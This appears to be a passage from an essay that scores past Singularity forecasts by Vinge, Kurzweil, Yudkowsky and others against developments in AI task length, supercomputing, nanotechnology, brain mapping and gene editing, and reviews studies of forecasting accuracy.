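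METR now finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated the same pace from an earlier update, compared with threefold yearly growth before 2024. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by November.

The movement's hardware formula can also be applied to task length. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings beyond 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would manage year-long tasks around October 2028, before Kurzweil's date. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, they would do so in mid-2030, after Kurzweil's date but in time for Vinge's. This calculation has the same weakness as the old ones, since nobody knows whether a year is the right threshold. Another reason for caution is that the speed-up since 2024, according to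 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training, and may be smaller elsewhere.

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In 1993 Vinge had proposed programs that let a person steer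 mathematical searches, so the proof is partly a success for intelligence amplification.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), however, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on ordinary office tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points higher. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

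A single model can be uneven in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a program can work out unfamiliar tasks. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6%. According to Latent Space, one of the company's leaders said at the September launch that AGI had arrived.

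Whether any of this meets Vinge's forecast depends on how much of human ability a mind has to surpass. On a loose reading, a machine, or a person working with one, only has to solve problems that the best people can't. The Riemann proof arguably qualifies, since mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years. But Vinge also wrote of an "intellectual runaway", which would require an AI to beat the best people at nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2030, including the research that produces its successor. Epoch AI's results suggest that the public models of November 2026 could not do this.

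A practical test of whether an AI has clearly passed the human level in a field of research is whether supervision by the best people in that field still improves its work. In chess, a person with a computer could beat a computer playing alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory, until the programs became so strong that the person no longer helped.

A bet provides a more exact test of Kurzweil's date. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, one of Foresight's early donors, $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the rules, three judges each spend two hours talking to the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least level with two of the three people for how human it seems. Programs can already pass much shorter tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California,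 San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Winning the bet would not confirm Kurzweil's broader forecast that the AI of 2029 will do everything a human can, because a program could pass this Turing test and still fail Epoch AI's tests.

### Computing power

The hardware forecasts were more accurate than almost any others. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach his high estimate of the brain's processing power, 10¹⁷ operations a second, between 2015 and 2024. The American supercomputer Summit passed that speed in 2018.

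Cheap hardware is further behind. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5080, at $999. Nvidia says it does about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, and up to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ of the very imprecise kind that AI programs can use. Moravec's forecast of 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s falls between these figures. Kurzweil forecast 10¹⁶ by about 2020, which is more than five times the higher figure and nearly 180 times the lower one. The card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer, but $1,000 in 1999 was worth almost $2,000 in 2025 dollars.

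The Riemann proof came eight years after Summit. Bostrom had allowed up to ten years for supercomputer power to reach AI researchers, so the delay fits the weaker reading of the formula, in which it predicts when research becomes affordable. But estimates of the brain's computing power varied so widely that a good fit with one of them is not strong evidence for the method.

### Nanotechnology

The most confident nanotechnology forecasts did worst. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. If he split the remaining 5% equally between arrival before 2002 and arrival after 2020 or never, he gave the second outcome 2.5%. Nanotechnology had not arrived by 2020, so a forecaster who gave that outcome 40% would have assigned sixteen times as much probability as Yudkowsky to what happened.

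Kurzweil's forecast for 2025 remained open longer, and James Lewis of the Foresight Institute wrote in 2018 that it could still conceivably come true. Kurzweil also expected nanotechnology-based manufacturing to be widespread by the late 2020s, with the design as the only real cost of a product. The late 2020s are not over, but 2025 has passed, and the manufacturing forecast depends on the earlier one.

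Researchers have made progress with three techniques that each do part of an assembler's job. One is the scanning probe, which can put atoms in chosen places. In 2016 a group at Delft University of Technology arranged thousands of atomic gaps on a copper surface to store a kilobyte of data. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing uses a scanning tunnelling microscope to choose where phosphorus atoms enter a silicon crystal, as in the early experiments that the National Research Council described in 2006. In December 2025 the company's researchers described a small quantum processor based on nine such atoms. These structures are tiny. The Delft memory holds about 8,000 bits, and a solid object with a million times that many atoms would still be too small to see with the naked eye.

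In DNA origami, chemists design short DNA strands that fold a long strand into a planned shape, and trillions of copies form at once in a test tube. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich built a DNA arm that electric fields could swing between chosen positions. But the forces that hold these shapes together are weak, and an arm of this kind cannot build diamond.

Designed proteins, the route Drexler proposed in 1981, have advanced the most. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI that predicts how natural proteins fold. Drexler had planned to avoid the folding problem because chemists couldn't solve it, but AlphaFold has since largely solved it. Biologists now design proteins that bind to chosen targets, as well as some simple enzymes. Nobody has used designed proteins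 to build a second generation of machines that can place molecules more freely.

| Technique | Puts parts in chosen places | Makes strong, rigid structures | Works in quantity | Copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning probes | yes | on a few surfaces | no | no |
| DNA structures | yes | no | yes | not without a chemist's help |
| Designed proteins | within one molecule | no | yes, in living cells | no, only the cell does |
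| Drexler's nanofactory | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) also counted the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines as a step towards the goal, but concluded that such manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible. Existing technology was far from the performance Drexler expected, as listed by Open Philanthropy, a funder that looked into the subject around 2015. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second. The whole system would make a 1 kg object in under three hours, and could double its own capacity in the same time.

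The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether the goal was feasible and how to reach it. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, thought the science was simply hard. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That is $15 million a year, or 1% of what the US government budgeted for all nanotechnology in 2015. The government did not fund such a programme, and Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to build the technology, so both explanations are still possible.

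Most of the movement's weapons forecasts depended on assemblers, which have not been built, so they remain almost untested. Grey goo and nanowar did not happen, but Freitas and Gubrud described what could follow once assemblers existed. Joy's fear of engineered disease doesn't depend on assemblers and remains as serious as it was in 2000.

### Brains, implants and genes

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning and modelling would be the hardest parts of uploading to forecast. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains about 500 million connections. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large as that sample, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons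 as the fly's.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring into a simple computer model and used it to predict which neurons control feeding. Most of their predictions held up when tested in living flies. This is the kind of model Hanson had in mind in 1994, but it covers only a small part of what a fly does.

Computing power for uploading is behind the roadmap's faster trend, under which $1 million would have bought 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2019. Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach that speed in the standard rankings, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

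Brain implants work, but they restore lost abilities rather than add new ones. Vinge thought in 1993 that a link carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke victims. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported about 8 bits a second for its first patient, a paralysed man who received his implant in January 2024 and uses it to move a cursor. Other groups have turned signals from the brain's speech areas into words. Vinge was right about the medical use but overestimated the speed it needed. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent.

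Gene editing has also advanced without raising intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR in late 2023, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene editor that they had taken about six months to make for his particular mutation. Parents can choose among embryos, but Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that picking the best of ten by genetic score would gain only about 2.5 IQ points on average. It is also too late for Vinge's biological route, since a child conceived in 2026 will be about four when his forecast window closes.

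### The order of arrival

In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in about 2010 and AI in 2020, if work on each continued at its pace at the time. Instead, AI has come close to human level while nanotechnology remains in the laboratory.

An error in the order matters more than an error in either date because the plan depended on the gap between them:

gap = date of AI − date of nanotechnology

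Yudkowsky expected assemblers ten years before human-level AI. If both had arrived twenty years late, the gap would have been the same, and his case for hurrying would have been as strong in 2020 as it was in 2000. If human-level AI instead arrives in 2029 and assemblers in 2045, his AI forecast would be only nine years off, which is respectable for a forecast made in 2000. But AI would then come sixteen years before assemblers, and his reason for hurrying would no longer apply.

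Yudkowsky's curve implied that spending five more years on an AI's safety would add a serious risk of nanotechnology arriving first. But an AI finished in either 2005 or 2010 would have arrived before nanotechnology, so any improvement in safety would have justified the wait.

Yudkowsky could not have known this in 2000, and most of the experts he relied on also expected assemblers soon, but he could have allowed for a long delay.

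The order in which superhuman AI and assemblers will arrive is not completely settled. No AI is yet superhuman in Vinge's general sense, and a powerful AI might design an assembler soon after it arrives, as Drexler once hoped automated engineering would. AI would still have come first, as Yudkowsky wanted, though without his plan.

Other rankings also look doubtful. Vinge thought intelligence amplification would be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, and Hanson thought uploading could come first. AI is now far ahead of both implants and uploading. Bostrom's 2002 list put misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence as a cause of extinction. A technology that arrives much later has less opportunity to do harm first, though Bostrom did not base his order only on dates.

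AI probably progressed further than assemblers partly because it made money along the way. Drexler expected every step towards an assembler to pay for itself, but this was truer of AI. Sales to video game players funded the graphics chips that AI researchers needed, and companies could sell each better model.

### Ninety-five AI predictions

A few famous forecasts are not a fair test of forecasters in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) attempted a fair test in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint of any range. Under this rule Vinge's window becomes 2017, so his forecast counts as a failure in 2026 although the window is still open.

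The forecasts commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill and that everyone should be much less certain about dates.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because there were only 15 of them and a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes most long-range ones. The similarity between experts' and journalists' guesses suggests that the experts' training did not produce their dates, though it doesn't prove that they guess badly. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, a discussion of the paper, Armstrong added that forecasters hardly ever cited each other. The Singularity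 movement was unusual in this respect, since its members read the same books.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular suspicion that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted uploading, and noticed that the dates they gave fell around their own seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

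Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of the expected death, about 17% would fall that close, so these data give little support to the Maes-Garreau law. The test doesn't rule out a weaker bias, in which people prefer dates they might live to see. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029. Vinge would have been 86 at the end of 2030, but he died in 2024. Yudkowsky was only 45 when his first date for the Singularity arrived.

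Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which takes a lot of ordinary work and is fairly predictable, from progress that needs new insights. Their example of an insight nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age hinted that a solution was not close, but an AI helped to produce a proof fourteen years after the paper. They considered brain emulation one of the few convincing cases of grind, yet it has moved much more slowly than AI. Even when the remaining work is known, its completion date can be predicted only if someone funds it.

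### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for other people to score them. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong took 172 statements about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, marking 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself had counted 102 of 108 of his predictions (94%) as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

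Armstrong repeated the exercise for 105 statements by Kurzweil about 2019, using more than 3,000 judgements from 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| Assessment | Share of judgements for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked them all false. One predicted phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell who was really in the room. The statement with the best mark was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The next best was that people would try to protect their privacy with strong encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. That was a much more impressive forecast in 1999.

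One reader of the first assessment thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation had become good only a few years before 2019, and a forecaster extending the methods of 1999 would probably not have predicted this. The reader also noted that few people in 1999 would have expected neural networks to be widely used.

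Some of Kurzweil's supporters argue that he is usually right but early. Most of his predictions for 2019 should then hold by 2029 if they come true ten years late, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. But Kurzweil's own motive for studying trends is a reason not to excuse such delays. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began because he thought technology businesses mostly fail through bad timing, not because they can't build their products.

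Nobody knows how well a sensible person would have scored by guessing. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance because many of the predictions were quite specific, but he could not calculate the chance rate. One reader remembered reading the book at school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. Similar notes from a few hundred readers would have made a good control group.

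The count also depends on how an assessor divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that local roads would not change. Forecasts can also come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. Both forecasts were false that year, but the pandemic briefly made them true in 2020.

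### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel's 2022 critique, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, used the examples that first came to mind, as he later explained, and did not attempt a count. He had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and decided to write after Yudkowsky published an essay that treated humanity's death from AI as almost certain. Two of the examples were clear failures, the early dates predicted for nanotechnology and for the Institute's own AI. Three were arguments about AI that he considered overconfident, and the last was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken account of this record.

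The most testable of the disputed examples comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power, working in a basement until its AI could rewrite itself. Garfinkel pointed out that AI had since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. The leading models since 2022 have come from very large companies, which strengthens Garfinkel's case.

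In a 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines, Yudkowsky defended his early dates by saying that almost nobody put probability distributions on such forecasts in 1999. But his January 2000 plan gave 95% and 65% ranges for when nanotechnology would arrive. He knew how to express uncertainty, and his ranges were much too narrow.

People replying to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* also debated the purpose of a forecasting record. AI researcher Richard Ngo, who trusted Yudkowsky's general direction more than his exact probabilities, argued that people who make few bold claims have no failures to count, so a method like Garfinkel's rewards caution over originality. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that exact probabilities matter to anyone deciding how to spend money. For example, work to prevent a deadly pandemic keeps half its value if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone,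 but only one ten-thousandth if the chance is 99.99%.

Ngo is right that a poor record on dates doesn't refute an argument about what AI will do. But in the 2000 plan, the choice of what to build first depended on dates, so the accuracy of the probabilities mattered a great deal.

### Forecasts that nobody can mark

Some forecasts, such as those in Moravec's *Mind Children*, are too vague for any of these methods. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, readers took several dates from the book. Besides the hardware dates of 2010 and 2030, a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" points to 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went back to the book, thought the 2028 date referred to hardware, and that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. Moravec's forecast could therefore be judged right, wrong or not yet due, depending on which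 passage a reader treats as the forecast.

A different problem is that some forecasts were conditional. Around 2015 Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that dangerous or transformative molecular manufacturing might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The decade has passed, but neither condition was met, so the forecast has not failed. The Singularity Institute had also made its dates depend heavily on funding. Such a condition is reasonable when the forecaster is asking for money, but it means the forecast can be proved wrong only if the funding is provided.

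Nobody checks forgotten forecasts against events. Magazines asked enthusiasts for dates more often than they asked sceptics, and people who thought an assembler was impossible had no date to offer. A collection of dated predictions therefore overstates how soon informed people expected the technology. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) instead examines five well-known cases closely, including Kurzweil's 1999 book. That method allows more attention to the reasoning, but the cases are famous partly because the predictions were bold.
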